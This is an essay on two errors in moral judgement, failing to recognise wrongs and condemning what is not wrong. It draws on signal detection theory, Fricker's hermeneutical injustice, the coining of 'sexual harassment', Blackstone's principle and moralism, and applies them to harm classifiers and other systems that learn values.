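# Under-naming and over-naming of wrongs: two kinds of error in systems that learn values

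## The two errors and the systems that can make them

Anyone who judges whether acts are wrong can make two kinds of error. Under-naming is failing to recognise a wrong, and over-naming is calling something a wrong when it is not. Statisticians call these false negatives and false positives. Juries, employers and friends have always made both. Several kinds of computer system can now make them too, because they learn from human writing and ratings what to treat as harmful, then apply what they learned to new cases. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about which error is worse and whether reducing one must increase the other.

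### Carmita Wood and an ordinary lie

In 1966 Carmita Wood took a job in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University, and five years later she became its first female administrative assistant. The promotion put her in regular contact with a professor. Clanchy (2023) recounts in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* that he would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers and make suggestive gestures in front of her. She developed chronic pain in her arm that several doctors could not relieve. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and had resigned by 1974.

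Wood then applied for unemployment benefit, which New York paid to people who had quit only if it accepted their reason as a good one. When an official asked for her reason, she could say only that it was personal. The state rejected her claim, and later her appeal, on the grounds that her reasons were "personal" and "non-compelling", according to *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation*, a press release by Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné (1975). The term "sexual harassment" did not exist when Wood first spoke to the official. Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné, activists at Cornell who had taken up her case, coined it while preparing publicity for a public meeting on the subject, as Baker (2005) describes in *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement*.

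Suppose a woman today finds out that her partner was in a bar when he said he was working late, and she tells her friends that he is gaslighting her. He lied to make her believe one false thing about one evening, but gaslighting means more than lying. In Michigan Public's *Are you sure you know what 'gaslighting' is?* (2026), the sociologist Paige Sweet describes it as trying to make someone seem or feel crazy. Kate Abramson, who wrote a book on the subject, distinguishes it from ordinary lying, which aims only to make the listener believe something. The word, which has spread from therapy to late-night television, comes from a play and its 1944 film version, in which a husband moves things around the house and tells his wife she is forgetful until she doubts her own grip on reality.

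### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists have a standard way of sorting such outcomes. It belongs to signal detection theory, which describes how an observer decides whether a faint signal is present. As Landy sets it out in *Signal Detection Theory*, the world is in one of two states, the observer gives one of two answers, and the combinations make four cells. With "a wrong" in place of "a signal", they look like this:

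| | The judge says "wrong" | The judge does not say "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| **The act is a wrong** | Hit | Miss (under-naming) |
| **The act is not a wrong** | False alarm (over-naming) | Correct rejection |

The office's decision to turn Wood away is a miss. If it had turned away a man who quit out of boredom and then falsely claimed that his employer had mistreated him, that would have been a correct rejection.

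The gaslighting remark is harder to place in the table because its cell depends on the question. The woman's answer is a hit if the question is whether the man did something wrong, but a false alarm if the question is whether he gaslit her. The same answer can be correct in a table for wrongs in general and an error in a table for one particular wrong, so a count of errors means little unless we know which question the judge was answering.

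### Why misses happen

A miss can occur because no concept exists for the wrong. A hermeneutical gap is the absence of a shared concept that people need to understand or communicate an experience. Where the gap exists because a group was shut out of making shared meanings, the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls the resulting wrong hermeneutical injustice. In *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance* (2016), she treats Wood as the "maximal" case, a woman who could not make proper sense of her treatment even to herself. (Fricker dates the episode to the late 1960s, several years too early.) Clanchy is more cautious about what Wood understood. Several commentators have pointed out that Wood took her story to a feminist consciousness-raising group, which suggests she had some idea of what had happened to her. Hardly anyone disputes that she could not make it intelligible to the official,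 and that is enough for a miss. It also shows that a concept can be missing from one place and present in another. By Fricker's account, a couple of years after the group first met, feminists readily named sexual harassment while the wider public still lacked the idea.

In other cases the judge has a concept, but it is too narrow. At the public meeting in May 1975, transcribed in Working Women United's *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), a secretary named Kate Harps described what happened after she stopped dating her boss. He suddenly found fault with her typing and her clothes, and with her being thirty seconds late. Things went more smoothly if she had lunch with him now and then. A friend raised the matter with Cornell's director of personnel, who asked whether the boss was touching her. He wasn't, and by Harps's account the director was interested only in harassment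 that involved touching. Police made a similar mistake with coercive control, a pattern of dominating someone by means such as monitoring their phone, controlling their money and isolating them. Antoine Decressac's *The words that do not exist* (2026) recalls that police files on such relationships recorded "no violence". Each incident sounded minor when a victim described it on its own.

People may also fail to apply a concept that is already adequate. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits sex discrimination in employment. Between 1974 and 1976, six federal district courts in the United States considered whether sexual coercion at work fell under that ban, and five decided that it did not, calling it a personal, isolated problem. In July 1977 a federal appeals court held that it did, and other reversals followed, as Baker recounts. On the appeals courts' reading, the concept of sex discrimination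 had covered such coercion all along.

All of these misses go in the same cell of the table, which records that a miss occurred but not why. The cause matters because the remedies have little in common. Telling the personnel director to investigate more carefully would have achieved nothing, because he would only have confirmed that nobody had touched Kate Harps.

### What counts as over-naming

The simplest form of over-naming, listed in the table as a false alarm, is calling something wrong when it isn't. Robin Stern, a psychoanalyst who has written on gaslighting, tells Michigan Public that people often misuse the word during arguments, and that a disagreement is not gaslighting. Someone who remembers last Tuesday differently and honestly says so has done nothing wrong.

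With inflation, by contrast, the fault is real but its seriousness is exaggerated. Someone who treats a white lie as an unforgivable betrayal has arguably identified the right kind of fault. A real wrong can also be given the wrong name. *No, that's not gaslighting*, a blog post from Dalhousie University, describes a quarrel in which Sam speaks hurtfully to Avery. Sam is harsh, but she does not deny anything that happened. It would be gaslighting if she had insisted that she was never late that week, when she was, or had suggested that a day at home had muddled Avery's sense of time. The lie about the bar usually involves both errors, since the name it is given does not fit and belongs to something worse.

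In a table that sorts acts only as wrong or not wrong, inflated and misnamed wrongs count as hits. A judge who called every discourtesy an atrocity would score perfectly as long as every discourtesy was slightly wrong. Separate tables for different wrongs catch some of these errors. With one table for gaslighting and another for lying, a lie misnamed as gaslighting is a false alarm in the first and, if the judge never calls it a lie, a miss in the second. Measuring severity requires some kind of scale, because a yes-or-no answer can't show how serious a wrong is.

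### Sensitivity and threshold

Two judges can make different errors because one sees the evidence more clearly, or because one is quicker to condemn. Landy separates these two causes with the example of a foggy street at night. You hear something like footsteps, catch a trace of perfume, half see an outline, and combine these into a single impression of how strong the evidence is that someone is there. That impression tends to be stronger when someone is there, but it varies, and an empty street sometimes gives a stronger impression than an occupied one.

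The threshold is how strong the evidence must be before the judge says "wrong". Sensitivity is how well the judge tells real wrongs from non-wrongs, whatever its readiness to say "wrong". In the standard model, where the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width in both cases, a quantity written d′ ("d prime") measures sensitivity:

d′ = (average evidence for real wrongs − average evidence for non-wrongs) ÷ spread

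Suppose d′ is 1, meaning the two averages are one standard deviation apart. A judge who puts the threshold midway between them will catch about 69% of real wrongs and condemn about 31% of innocent acts. Lowering the threshold to the average for innocent acts raises the share of wrongs caught to 84%, but condemns half of all innocent acts. Raising it to the average for real wrongs cuts false alarms to 16%, but misses half of real wrongs. Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. A judge with a d′ of 2 and a midway threshold does better on both counts, catching 84% of real wrongs and condemning 16% of innocent acts. The first judge could not match both rates at any threshold.

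Where the threshold should sit depends on how common real wrongs are and how much harm each error does. "Sensitivity" here means the ability to tell wrongs from non-wrongs, whereas in medicine, as Landy notes, it means the hit rate, the share of sick patients whom a test picks out. A judge who calls everything wrong has a hit rate of 100% but cannot tell a wrong from a non-wrong.

### Breadth

Breadth is the range of cases a concept covers, and it is separate from sensitivity and threshold. People disagreed about the breadth of "sexual harassment" from the term's first months. Cornell's personnel director apparently limited it to touching. Lin Farley, one of the activists who coined the term, gave New York City's Commission on Human Rights a list that ran from constant leering to forced sexual relations (Nemy, *Women Begin to Speak Out Against Sexual Harassment at Work*, August 1975). Susan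 Madar, who also spoke at the Ithaca meeting, went further and included employers who passed her over because they did not find her attractive enough.

Concepts of this kind also change breadth over time. *Concept Creep* (Haslam, 2016) gives that name to the spread of harm-related concepts in psychology, both horizontally, to new kinds of case, and vertically, to milder ones. *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?* (Xiao, Baes and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both with bullying, which in the 1970s meant repeated, intentional aggression among children, aimed at someone weaker. The concept spread horizontally when people applied it to offices and social media, and vertically when they dropped the requirement of repetition. But not all such concepts become milder. Xiao and colleagues expected the words that appear near "anxiety" and "depression" to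 have become less severe between 1970 and 2018, but they had become more severe in both of the large text collections searched.

A broader concept and a lower threshold of evidence both produce more verdicts of "wrong", so the two are easy to confuse from outside. A personnel officer who counts only touching as harassment, but will act on a rumour of it, has a narrow concept and a low threshold. A colleague who also counts pressure over lunch dates, but insists on a witness, has a broader concept and a higher threshold. They might uphold the same number of complaints in a year but agree on very few of them.

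Having a concept that is too narrow or too broad also differs from misapplying one. The director who asked about touching applied his concept correctly, so any error was in the concept itself. A manager who agrees that the treatment Harps describes would be harassment, but does not believe her, has the right concept and is wrong about the facts. The two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart. The district judges of 1974 to 1976 may have misapplied the law's concept of sex discrimination or correctly applied a narrower one of their own, and their rulings alone do not settle which.

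### Systems that learn values

A moral value learner is a system that infers from text, ratings or written principles which acts count as wrong, and applies what it inferred to new cases. The simplest example is a harm classifier, a program that sorts messages or images into harmful and harmless. Its developers have people label thousands of examples and fit the program to reproduce the labels. The program then scores each new item and blocks those that score above a threshold set by the operator. The operator can change the threshold in an afternoon. The breadth of what the program treats as harmful comes from the labels and the instructions given to the labellers, so changing it may mean labelling the examples again.

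A model of human ratings learns from people's choices between two replies to the same request, and developers use its predictions of such choices to train a chatbot. No one has to label anything as wrong. The choices reflect moral disapproval mixed with other reactions, such as impatience at long answers and a liking for a friendly tone, so a rater's failure to notice a wrong looks the same in the data as a judgement that there was none.

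Developers can also train a language model on written principles. They might write that it should not help anyone harass another person, have a model compare draft answers with that principle, and reinforce the answers that fit it better. The principle supplies the word "harass", but which acts the model applies it to depends largely on how people used the word in the text the model learned language from, and on any examples the developers add.

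### Who fills in the rows

A classifier trained on the decisions of the New York benefits office in 1974 would have learned to file complaints like Wood's under "personal". It would have scored very well when tested on further decisions from the same office.

Counting errors requires a reference standard, the set of verdicts taken as correct. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the standard by deciding on each trial whether to show the signal. With moral wrongs, somebody must already know which acts are wrong. The benefits office had made a correct rejection by its own standard, and its decision became a miss only under a standard that Farley and others were still arguing for. Experts do not fully agree on gaslighting either. Stern calls it a deliberate effort to undermine another person's reality, while Sweet says it is more often a defence mechanism than pure malice. If a man does it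 without quite meaning to, calling it gaslighting could be a hit by Sweet's standard and a false alarm by Stern's.

Nothing about a new name shows that it corrects a miss. Denise Rush, a union committeewoman at a factory near Cornell, told the 1975 meeting that on the day someone handed out leaflets for the meeting at her plant, the men yelled "That's sexual harassment!" whenever anybody did anything, and laughed. To them the phrase was a false alarm, and if their verdicts had been the reference standard, it would have appeared in the table as one.

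## The case that missing a real wrong is worse

Many people think under-naming is the worse error, partly because the victim of a wrong that nobody recognises may have no way even to object, whereas the target of a false accusation can at least deny it. Carmita Wood, for example, struggled without the phrase "sexual harassment", which the men who laughed at it had never needed. Miranda Fricker's theory of hermeneutical injustice develops this idea most fully, although it covers only under-naming and does not rank the two errors.

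### Gaps, luck and injustice

Fricker starts from the concepts that a whole society shares, which she later described as only those meanings that just about anyone can use and expect others to understand. Smaller groups often have concepts of their own, and Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, calls this hermeneutical dissent. Critics complained that Fricker had overlooked such groups. She replies that her account always had room for them, and that their concepts are little use with an employer or jury that has never come across them.

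Some people have far more say than others over which concepts enter the shared stock. In her 2007 book, Fricker mentions those who work in journalism, academia, politics and the law. McGlynn, in *Epistemic Injustice*, a critical survey of her theory, adds entertainment executives and religious leaders. When a group is largely absent from such positions, the shared concepts tend to suit other people's lives better than its members' lives. Fricker calls such a group hermeneutically marginalised.

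On Fricker's account, a gap in the shared concepts is an injustice only if it leaves someone unable to understand or communicate an important part of her life, and only if it exists because her group was marginalised. The professor who harassed Wood presumably had no concept of sexual harassment either, but this did him no harm, since he had nothing to protest about. Someone harmed by a gap with a different cause is merely unlucky. Fricker's example is a person with a medical condition that affects his social behaviour and that nobody has yet identified, so he cannot explain himself and other people misunderstand him.

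The philosopher Shelley Tremain, whose reply McGlynn discusses, thinks Fricker draws this line in the wrong place. People with conditions that others notice but do not understand may be a marginalised group, and their exclusion may be part of why nobody has identified their conditions. If so, telling injustice from bad luck requires knowing why the research never happened, which may be hard to find out.

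### What the gap costs

Fricker's second case, after Wood's, is that of Wendy Sanford, who had postpartum depression in the late 1960s without knowing the condition existed. She was low, irritable and despairing after her child was born, and both she and her husband thought she was failing as a parent. She then learned about the illness at a workshop on women's medical and sexual health at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By her own account, she realised within forty-five minutes that what they had both blamed her for was "a combination of physiological things and a real societal thing, isolation".

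The cognitive harm was that Sanford misunderstood her own condition, and guilt made it harder to bear. The communicative harm was that she could not tell her husband what was wrong, and he had no better concept to guess with. She also lost remedies, because nobody offers treatment for a character flaw. Romdenh-Romluc (2016) points out in *Hermeneutical injustice* that calling something postnatal depression classifies it as a medical condition, so blame is out of place and the mother ought to get support and treatment. Fricker adds that a gap can damage a person's sense of who he is. Her example is the narrator of Edmund White's novel *A Boy's Own Story*, who grows up gay in 1950s America and can think of his sexuality only as a sickness.

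Sanford's case is an odd example of failing to recognise a wrong, however, because depression is not a wrong. She and her husband believed in a fault that did not exist, which in signal detection terms is a false alarm. They made this error because they lacked a concept, and learning the concept corrected it. They may also have missed a wrong, if her husband's blame or her isolation was unjust. The case is good evidence that missing concepts do harm, but weaker evidence that misses are worse than false alarms, because much of the harm came from a false alarm.

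Victims can suffer the communicative harm even when they fully understand their situation. In Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, which Fricker also uses, a religious fanatic stalks Joe, a science journalist. Joe knows what is happening, but the police tell him that trying to convert someone is not an offence. In other cases the listener has a concept that the victim lacks. Bartlett (2022) notes in *Children and Marginalization* that abused children often have no adequate concept of abuse, although social workers do.

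Fricker holds that hermeneutical injustice comes from unfair social arrangements and has no culprits. The philosopher José Medina disagrees, because listeners can make more or less effort to understand. For example, the police officer lost patience with Joe, and a better officer might have asked another question.

### Joe and the dog-fighters

Romdenh-Romluc argues that Fricker's conditions for hermeneutical injustice exclude some people who suffer it and include some who do not. Joe is a white, educated, heterosexual man who writes for a living, so he has more influence than most over shared meanings. If hermeneutical injustice requires marginalisation, he seems to be merely unlucky. Fricker says he is marginalised on this one matter. Romdenh-Romluc objects that this marginalisation is his failure to make his partner and the police understand, which is the injustice it is supposed to explain.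 The same problem arises for male victims of rape and domestic violence. Ideas about masculinity stop others from understanding them, and she finds it very hard to believe that this is only bad luck.

She gives dog-fighters and badger-baiters as examples of people the theory wrongly includes. Both pastimes are illegal in Britain, and those who take part are typically white working-class men, a group with little access to law or journalism. They regard their sport as a legitimate tradition, but most other people see it only as barbaric, so they risk prison. They appear to meet all of Fricker's conditions. Members of the English Defence League, an anti-Islamic street movement that calls itself a human rights organisation, appear to meet them too. Hardly anyone thinks that justice requires the rest of the country to adopt their way of describing themselves.

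A defender of Fricker might reply that the British already have concepts of tradition and human rights but refuse to apply them here, so there is no gap. Romdenh-Romluc answers with an imaginary case in which doctors recognise postnatal depression until sceptics persuade everyone that it is a myth. The mothers would be as badly off as Sanford was, even though everyone knew the concept.

She traces the trouble to two ideas that Fricker's theory needs but cannot combine. The first is that it is unjust for some groups to have much more power than others over shared meanings, whatever those meanings are, so the dog-fighters have a grievance. The second is that only some meanings deserve to be shared, which explains why we sympathise with Joe. Truth does not reliably show which meanings deserve this. If cultural norms partly determine what counts as a mental illness, then gay people in the 1950s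 who denied that they were ill were saying something false by the norms of the time, but nobody now thinks that was a good reason to ignore them.

This limits how far Fricker's theory supports the view that misses are worse. The theory identifies people whom others have shut out. Their exclusion is a good reason to listen to them, but they can still be mistaken about who is wronging them. In *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, Haslanger (2020) similarly holds that consciousness raising, the kind of group discussion in which Wood took part, can give people a warranted claim against others, but that not everything that seems to raise consciousness is warranted.

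### Wrongs without a special harm

Fricker also thinks every epistemic injustice, meaning every injustice to someone as a knower, involves a primary harm distinct from consequences such as losing a job. McGlynn finds no plausible account of this harm in cases of hermeneutical injustice. The existing proposals either repeat the definition of hermeneutical injustice or describe damage that only sometimes follows from it.

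One response is to drop the notion of epistemic harm, because people can wrong someone without harming them. In an example from the philosopher James Woodward, a racist ticket seller refuses to sell a black traveller a seat on a plane, which then crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal wronged the traveller even though it saved his life. Similarly, a listener might disbelieve a woman out of prejudice but be too polite to show it, or she might have been hoping he wouldn't believe her. On many theories of well-being she is no worse off, yet he has still treated her unjustly. If epistemic injustice required a special harm, whether it existed at all would depend on which theory of well-being was correct.

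These examples mostly concern prejudice about who is believable. The argument doesn't change the ordinary harms, since Sanford was still miserable and Wood still lost her benefit. But it removes one reason for ranking misses as worse than false alarms, namely that misses inflict a special injury on people as knowers. Without that injury, the comparison depends on ordinary harms such as misery and lost income, which false accusations also cause.

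### Errors that nobody reports

Another argument does not depend on Fricker's conditions. People wrongly condemned by a judge usually know it and have good reason to complain. People wronged in a way that nobody can name either file no complaint or, like Wood, file one that officials record as something else. Fricker observes that people cannot pass on knowledge to others who cannot understand it. So if the operators of a moral value learner correct it in response to complaints, most of their corrections will concern false alarms.

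Suppose a program reviews 2,000 messages a month, half of which are real wrongs. It has a d′ of 1 and a threshold midway between the average scores for wrongs and non-wrongs, so it makes about 309 errors of each kind. Half of the people it wrongly condemns complain, but only one in twenty victims of the wrongs it misses do. The operators receive 154 complaints that the program is too harsh and 15 that it is too lenient. They raise the threshold by half a standard deviation, still receive more complaints about harshness than leniency, and raise it again.

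| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Complaints about misses | Complaints about false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | 309 | 309 | 15 | 154 |
| Half a standard deviation higher | 500 | 159 | 25 | 79 |
| One standard deviation higher | 691 | 67 | 35 | 33 |

The complaints now roughly balance, so the operators stop. Errors have risen from 618 to 758, and the program misses more than two-thirds of real wrongs, even though complaints have fallen from 169 a month to 68. If no victim could name the wrong, the complaints would never balance, and the operators would keep raising the threshold until the program labelled almost nothing as wrong.

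The same process can narrow the program's concept of harm. Suppose the operators retrain it on its own past verdicts, changing only those that were successfully appealed. Every unreported miss is then labeled as innocent conduct in the training data. Checking a random sample of the messages the program let through would work only if the checkers had the missing concept themselves. Fricker describes a similar loop among people. When prejudiced listeners dismiss what members of a group say, the group contributes less to the shared concepts, and its members then find it harder to make themselves understood.

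The figures in the table depend on assumptions about who complains, and different assumptions would reverse the result. Once a wrong has a name, victims and campaigners may complain more than anyone. Some false alarms also draw no complaints. A man whose friends drop him over a rumour may never learn why, and a program can block a message without telling the sender.

Where victims do stay silent, complaints undercount missed wrongs, but we can't infer from this how bad each one is. Undercounting is still a serious problem, because an error that nobody notices can continue for decades. However, a lack of complaints is poor evidence of a hidden wrong, since people also don't complain when nothing is wrong.

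### A wrong we have not noticed

History may offer better evidence of hidden wrongs. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that modern Western societies are probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He defines this as wrongdoing that is closer to death or slavery than to insult, has a vast number of victims, and implicates many members of society. Almost every past society was guilty of one, and he suspects that many of those responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans congratulated themselves for abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks it naive to assume that ours is the first generation without such a blind spot.

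He also argues from probability. Suppose we are 95% confident, on each of fifteen independent questions such as abortion, imprisonment and world poverty, that our present practice is not catastrophic. The chance that we are right about all fifteen is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46%, which leaves a 54% chance that at least one practice is a catastrophe. Williams considers this estimate conservative, partly because some of the possibilities exclude each other. For example, we might be punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently, but not both. If all fifteen catastrophes excluded each other, the chance of one would rise to 75%.

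But mistakes can also share a cause. Someone who is wrong about the moral standing of pigs may be wrong about fetuses for the same reason, and the more the fifteen possibilities overlap like this, the lower the chance that at least one is real. If either all of them were real or none were, that chance would be only 5%. The argument from history does not depend on this arithmetic. Both arguments assume that a whole society can be wrong by some standard other than its own, and Williams addresses them to readers who already accept that.

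Any such catastrophe would be a miss, because we would not see that we were doing wrong. But several on Williams's list would result from naming wrongs that do not exist. If fetuses turn out not to matter morally, he suggests, the victims may be the million or so American women a year who become pregnant by accident and have the baby because their culture taught them they should. Another candidate is the imprisonment of at least one and a half million Americans who would be free if the United States locked people up at the rate of Britain, Canada or Mexico. Condemning more readily could make either of these worse.

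A high chance that some unknown wrong exists also does not justify naming any particular one. With fifteen candidates at 5% each, someone who condemned a single practice would have a 95% chance of being mistaken. Someone who condemned all fifteen could expect to be right about fewer than one and wrong about more than fourteen. A small chance of a terrible wrong may still be a good reason for caution, but people can be cautious without condemning a practice. For example, someone who is unsure whether killing pigs is wrong can give up pork without accusing her neighbours of complicity in murder.

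Williams accepts this kind of hedging but thinks it cannot go far. Neither fighting more foreign wars nor fighting fewer is the safe choice, money spent guarding against one catastrophe can't be spent on another, and nobody can guard against a wrong that nobody has thought of. He would instead devote resources on the scale of a war to intellectual progress, especially in ethics, and keep laws easy to change. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 but the states did not ratify. It would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. By the same reasoning, the developers of a moral value learner should keep its concepts open to revision and look for what it misses, which is different from training it to condemn more.

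### New concepts or broader ones

A judge who misses real wrongs does not always need broader concepts. Wood's supporters coined a new term instead of stretching "assault" to cover leering. Sanford needed an existing, quite specific concept. A vaguer one, such as unhappiness, would not have explained her condition or excused her. But a new concept can be broad from the start. According to an account McGlynn quotes, the women who chose "sexual harassment" wanted something to cover "a whole range of subtle and unsubtle persistent behaviors".

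In other cases the argument does favour broadening the concept. Bartlett discusses work by Katharine Jenkins and Arlene Lo on rape and child abuse, where the public's working concept is often narrower than the official one. Some people do not realise that a husband can rape his wife, or that abuse can be psychological. They need a broader concept, which the law or the professions can already supply. Bartlett agrees, but cautions that official definitions tend to leave out what matters most to victims, such as fear and betrayal, and should not simply replace victims' own concepts.

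In each of these cases, someone could point to a specific kind of mistreatment that the old concept left out. Bartlett is less sure about milder cases. He wonders whether adults who let children keep believing that ketchup is a vegetable are doing them a hermeneutical injustice, and he leaves the question open.

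## The case that naming a false wrong is worse

Other people think over-naming is the worse error. Wendy Sanford's story partly supports them, since much of her misery came from the false belief, which her husband shared, that she was at fault. Nobody denounced her in public or punished her, and a false wrong can do far more damage when other people join in the blame or the law enforces it.

### Blame and the burden of proof

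Calling an act wrong usually invites others to do something about it. *The Problem with Morality* (Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) reviews research in which people treat their moral beliefs both as objectively true and as a call to action. Nobody feels obliged to oppose someone who thinks that 13 is divisible by 5, but people often want to punish someone who violates a value they hold sacred, and sometimes also anyone who does not join in the punishment. In one experiment, participants read about Robert, who had to choose between spending $100,000 to save a child's life and spending it on hospital improvements. He saved the child, but participants still chose to punish him for having considered the hospital improvements. Other studies found that people who believed a defendant was guilty before his trial cared less about due process.

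If condemnation gathers momentum like this, it seems fair to make the accuser justify it before it starts. Criminal courts do this by making the prosecution prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". The idea is much older. In a passage of Genesis that *n Guilty Men* quotes, God agrees to spare a city if it contains as few as ten righteous people. *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* points out that nobody takes Blackstone's number literally. *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle* states the principle behind it, which is that courts should minimise false convictions even if this means more false acquittals and more errors overall.

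The operators described earlier, who kept raising their program's threshold in response to complaints, made a trade of this kind. The program ended up with 691 misses and 67 false alarms, or about ten misses for every false alarm. Compared with the midway threshold, it flagged 242 fewer innocent messages but missed 382 more real wrongs. Although this added 140 errors in total, anyone who thinks a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss should welcome the change.

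People usually argue that naming a false wrong is worse because a false conviction does more harm than a false acquittal. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) finds this argument incomplete. Blackstone's principle, which prefers false acquittals to false convictions, became prominent when death was the only penalty for many crimes, and most sentences today are much lighter. The argument also covers only individual cases, not how a preference for acquittal changes the whole system. For example, if many guilty people are acquitted, an acquittal does less to clear an innocent person's name. The article concludes that innocent defendants may gain less from the principle than its supporters assume, and might even lose, though the size of these effects is uncertain.

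Laudan (2015), in *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent*, complains that there are more than two dozen careful studies of false convictions but almost none of false acquittals, although guilty people who go free may commit more crimes. According to Findley's critique, *Reducing Error* (2018), Laudan concludes that false acquittals are the much bigger problem and wants to imprison many more violent offenders. Findley calls Laudan's data meager. In a passage quoted on the blog Quantitative Jurisprudence, he also argues that the burden of proof was never based on comparing the harms of the two errors, and that even an exact measure of those harms would not justify setting it that way. One possible reason is that the state itself harms an innocent person it imprisons, whereas it only fails to prevent the crimes of a guilty person it releases.

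Many people do not share Blackstone's preference. In surveys of more than 12,000 people, Garrett and Mitchell (2023, *Error Aversions and Due Process*) found that most Americans consider the two errors equally bad, while a sizeable minority think false acquittals are worse. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* reports that mock jurors with either view were more likely to convict. Defenders of Blackstone therefore cannot simply appeal to common sense, although the popularity of a view does not settle which error is worse.

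It is also unclear how far a rule for criminal courts applies to moral judgement in general. Carmita Wood needed the benefits office to accept that she had a good reason for leaving her job, not to punish the professor. A mistake in her favour would have cost New York some unemployment benefit. The argument from the burden of proof supports demanding strong evidence before blaming or punishing someone, but it gives much less reason to demand it before helping someone.

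Blackstone's principle has another limit, which makes over-naming look worse. The principle deals only with doubt about the facts, such as whether the defendant was the thief. When the law forbids something harmless, convicting someone for doing it is unjust even if the facts are beyond doubt.

### False wrongs in history

Buchanan and Powell (2018), in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, list ten types of moral progress. One is coming to recognise that something is wrong, and their examples include duelling, torture, unwanted sexual advances at work and forcing sex on one's spouse. Another is the opposite change, which they call proper de-moralisation, when people rightly stop condemning something, such as masturbation, interracial marriage, gay sex, premarital sex or lending money at interest. They don't list blasphemy, but they count greater freedom from religious persecution as progress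 and deny that a divine command is enough to make an act wrong. They assume a broadly liberal outlook without defending it, so their examples will not persuade someone who thinks premarital sex is a sin.

Buchanan and Powell use the term "surplus moral constraints" for limits that people mistakenly believe morality places on them. Some of these constraints work through punishment or social pressure, and others through conscience. A gay man who believes that gay sex is sinful may deny himself intimacy and partnership long after his country has legalised it, or suffer shame and guilt if he doesn't. These constraints can also harm a whole society. Where people think it wrong for women to earn money outside the home, women depend on men and have little political influence, which makes it harder to end domestic abuse and honour killings.

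The argument that the target of a false accusation can at least deny it is weaker when he has accepted the false wrong as a matter of conscience. He will not deny the accusation, because he makes it himself. The gay narrator of *A Boy's Own Story* was in much the same position.

False wrongs can also last for centuries. Buchanan and Powell think some of them once had a use. The biblical ban on simmering a young goat in its mother's milk may have kept people away from a rival Canaanite ritual. Other rules may have served only to train people in obedience, much as soldiers practise drills that are useless in battle. Some rules survive even though hardly anyone likes them. Many duellists thought duelling irrational, but nobody wanted to be the first to refuse a challenge, because others would think it disgraceful. A prohibition's long survival is therefore poor evidence that what it prohibits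 is wrong.

Buchanan and Powell accept the conservative reply that an old rule may do good in ways nobody understands. Stigma against unmarried mothers hurts the women who bear it, but in an unjust society that gives such mothers no support, the stigma might conceivably leave women as a whole better off. They suggest trying changes on a small scale, as when some jurisdictions allowed gay marriage before others did. They also give examples of people who stopped condemning real wrongs. Nazi ideology led many ordinary Germans to believe that conduct they had considered immoral towards anyone was permissible, or even obligatory, towards Jews.

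Opposing examples like that make it hard to show from history that over-naming is the worse error. Buchanan and Powell do not claim that it is, and they allow that treating a being as if it did not matter morally, when it does, will often be more harmful than the reverse. But over-naming has historically been common and hard for the people doing it to notice. Williams argued that because almost every past society committed some great wrong without seeing it, ours probably does too. By the same reasoning, we probably condemn some things that are harmless.

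### Moralism and trumped-up wrongs

Some people over-name out of habit. Vaccarezza and Zuolo (2025), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, define moralism as a failure of moral judgement in which a person claims a moral authority over others that she does not have, or gives moral considerations too much weight against other considerations. They distinguish four kinds of moralism, each with an opposite failure.

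| Kind of moralism | What the judge does | Opposite failure |
|---|---|---|
| Arrogance | Judges people without the standing to do so | Indifference |
| Absolutism | Treats matters such as taste or manners as moral ones | Relativism |
| Overdemandingness | Treats an optional good deed as a duty | Underdemandingness |
| Rigidity | Allows no exceptions or excuses | Leniency |

Absolutism is the clearest form of over-naming. Overdemandingness is another, as when a friend criticizes you for giving only a small sum to a refugee charity when you had no duty to give more. Rigid judges may have the right rule but condemn people who had a good excuse for breaking it. Arrogance doesn't have to involve over-naming. A stranger who emails you about your failings as a spouse may be right about all of them, even though it isn't a stranger's place to criticize you for them.

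On Vaccarezza and Zuolo's account, moralism becomes a vice when the verdicts come from a settled disposition, so a single mistaken verdict is not enough. Better evidence about one case may do little good for a judge with that disposition, who will overreach again in the next. Their theory explains why condemning too readily is a fault of character as well as a mistake, but they consider condemning too little equally a fault.

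*Moral Grandstanding* (Tosi and Warmke, 2016) suggests a motive for over-naming. People grandstand when they use moral talk to convince others that they are morally respectable. One way to do this is "trumping up", or insisting on a moral problem where there is none. Someone who objects to what everyone else finds innocent may seem to have a keener moral sense than others. Grandstanders also exaggerate real faults. In the paper's example, Ann wants to censure a senator, so Biff demands his removal from office, and Cal then proposes criminal charges.

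Tosi and Warmke argue that grandstanding harms moral discussion, because listeners become cynical about why anyone makes moral claims and groups drift towards extreme positions as members try to outdo one another. They also consider it disrespectful, because the grandstander exploits a practice that works only if most people use it sincerely. They support parts of this argument with research on how people compare themselves with others, but they do not measure how often people trump up wrongs. They admit that grandstanding sometimes does good, for instance by drawing attention to a problem that people would otherwise have ignored.

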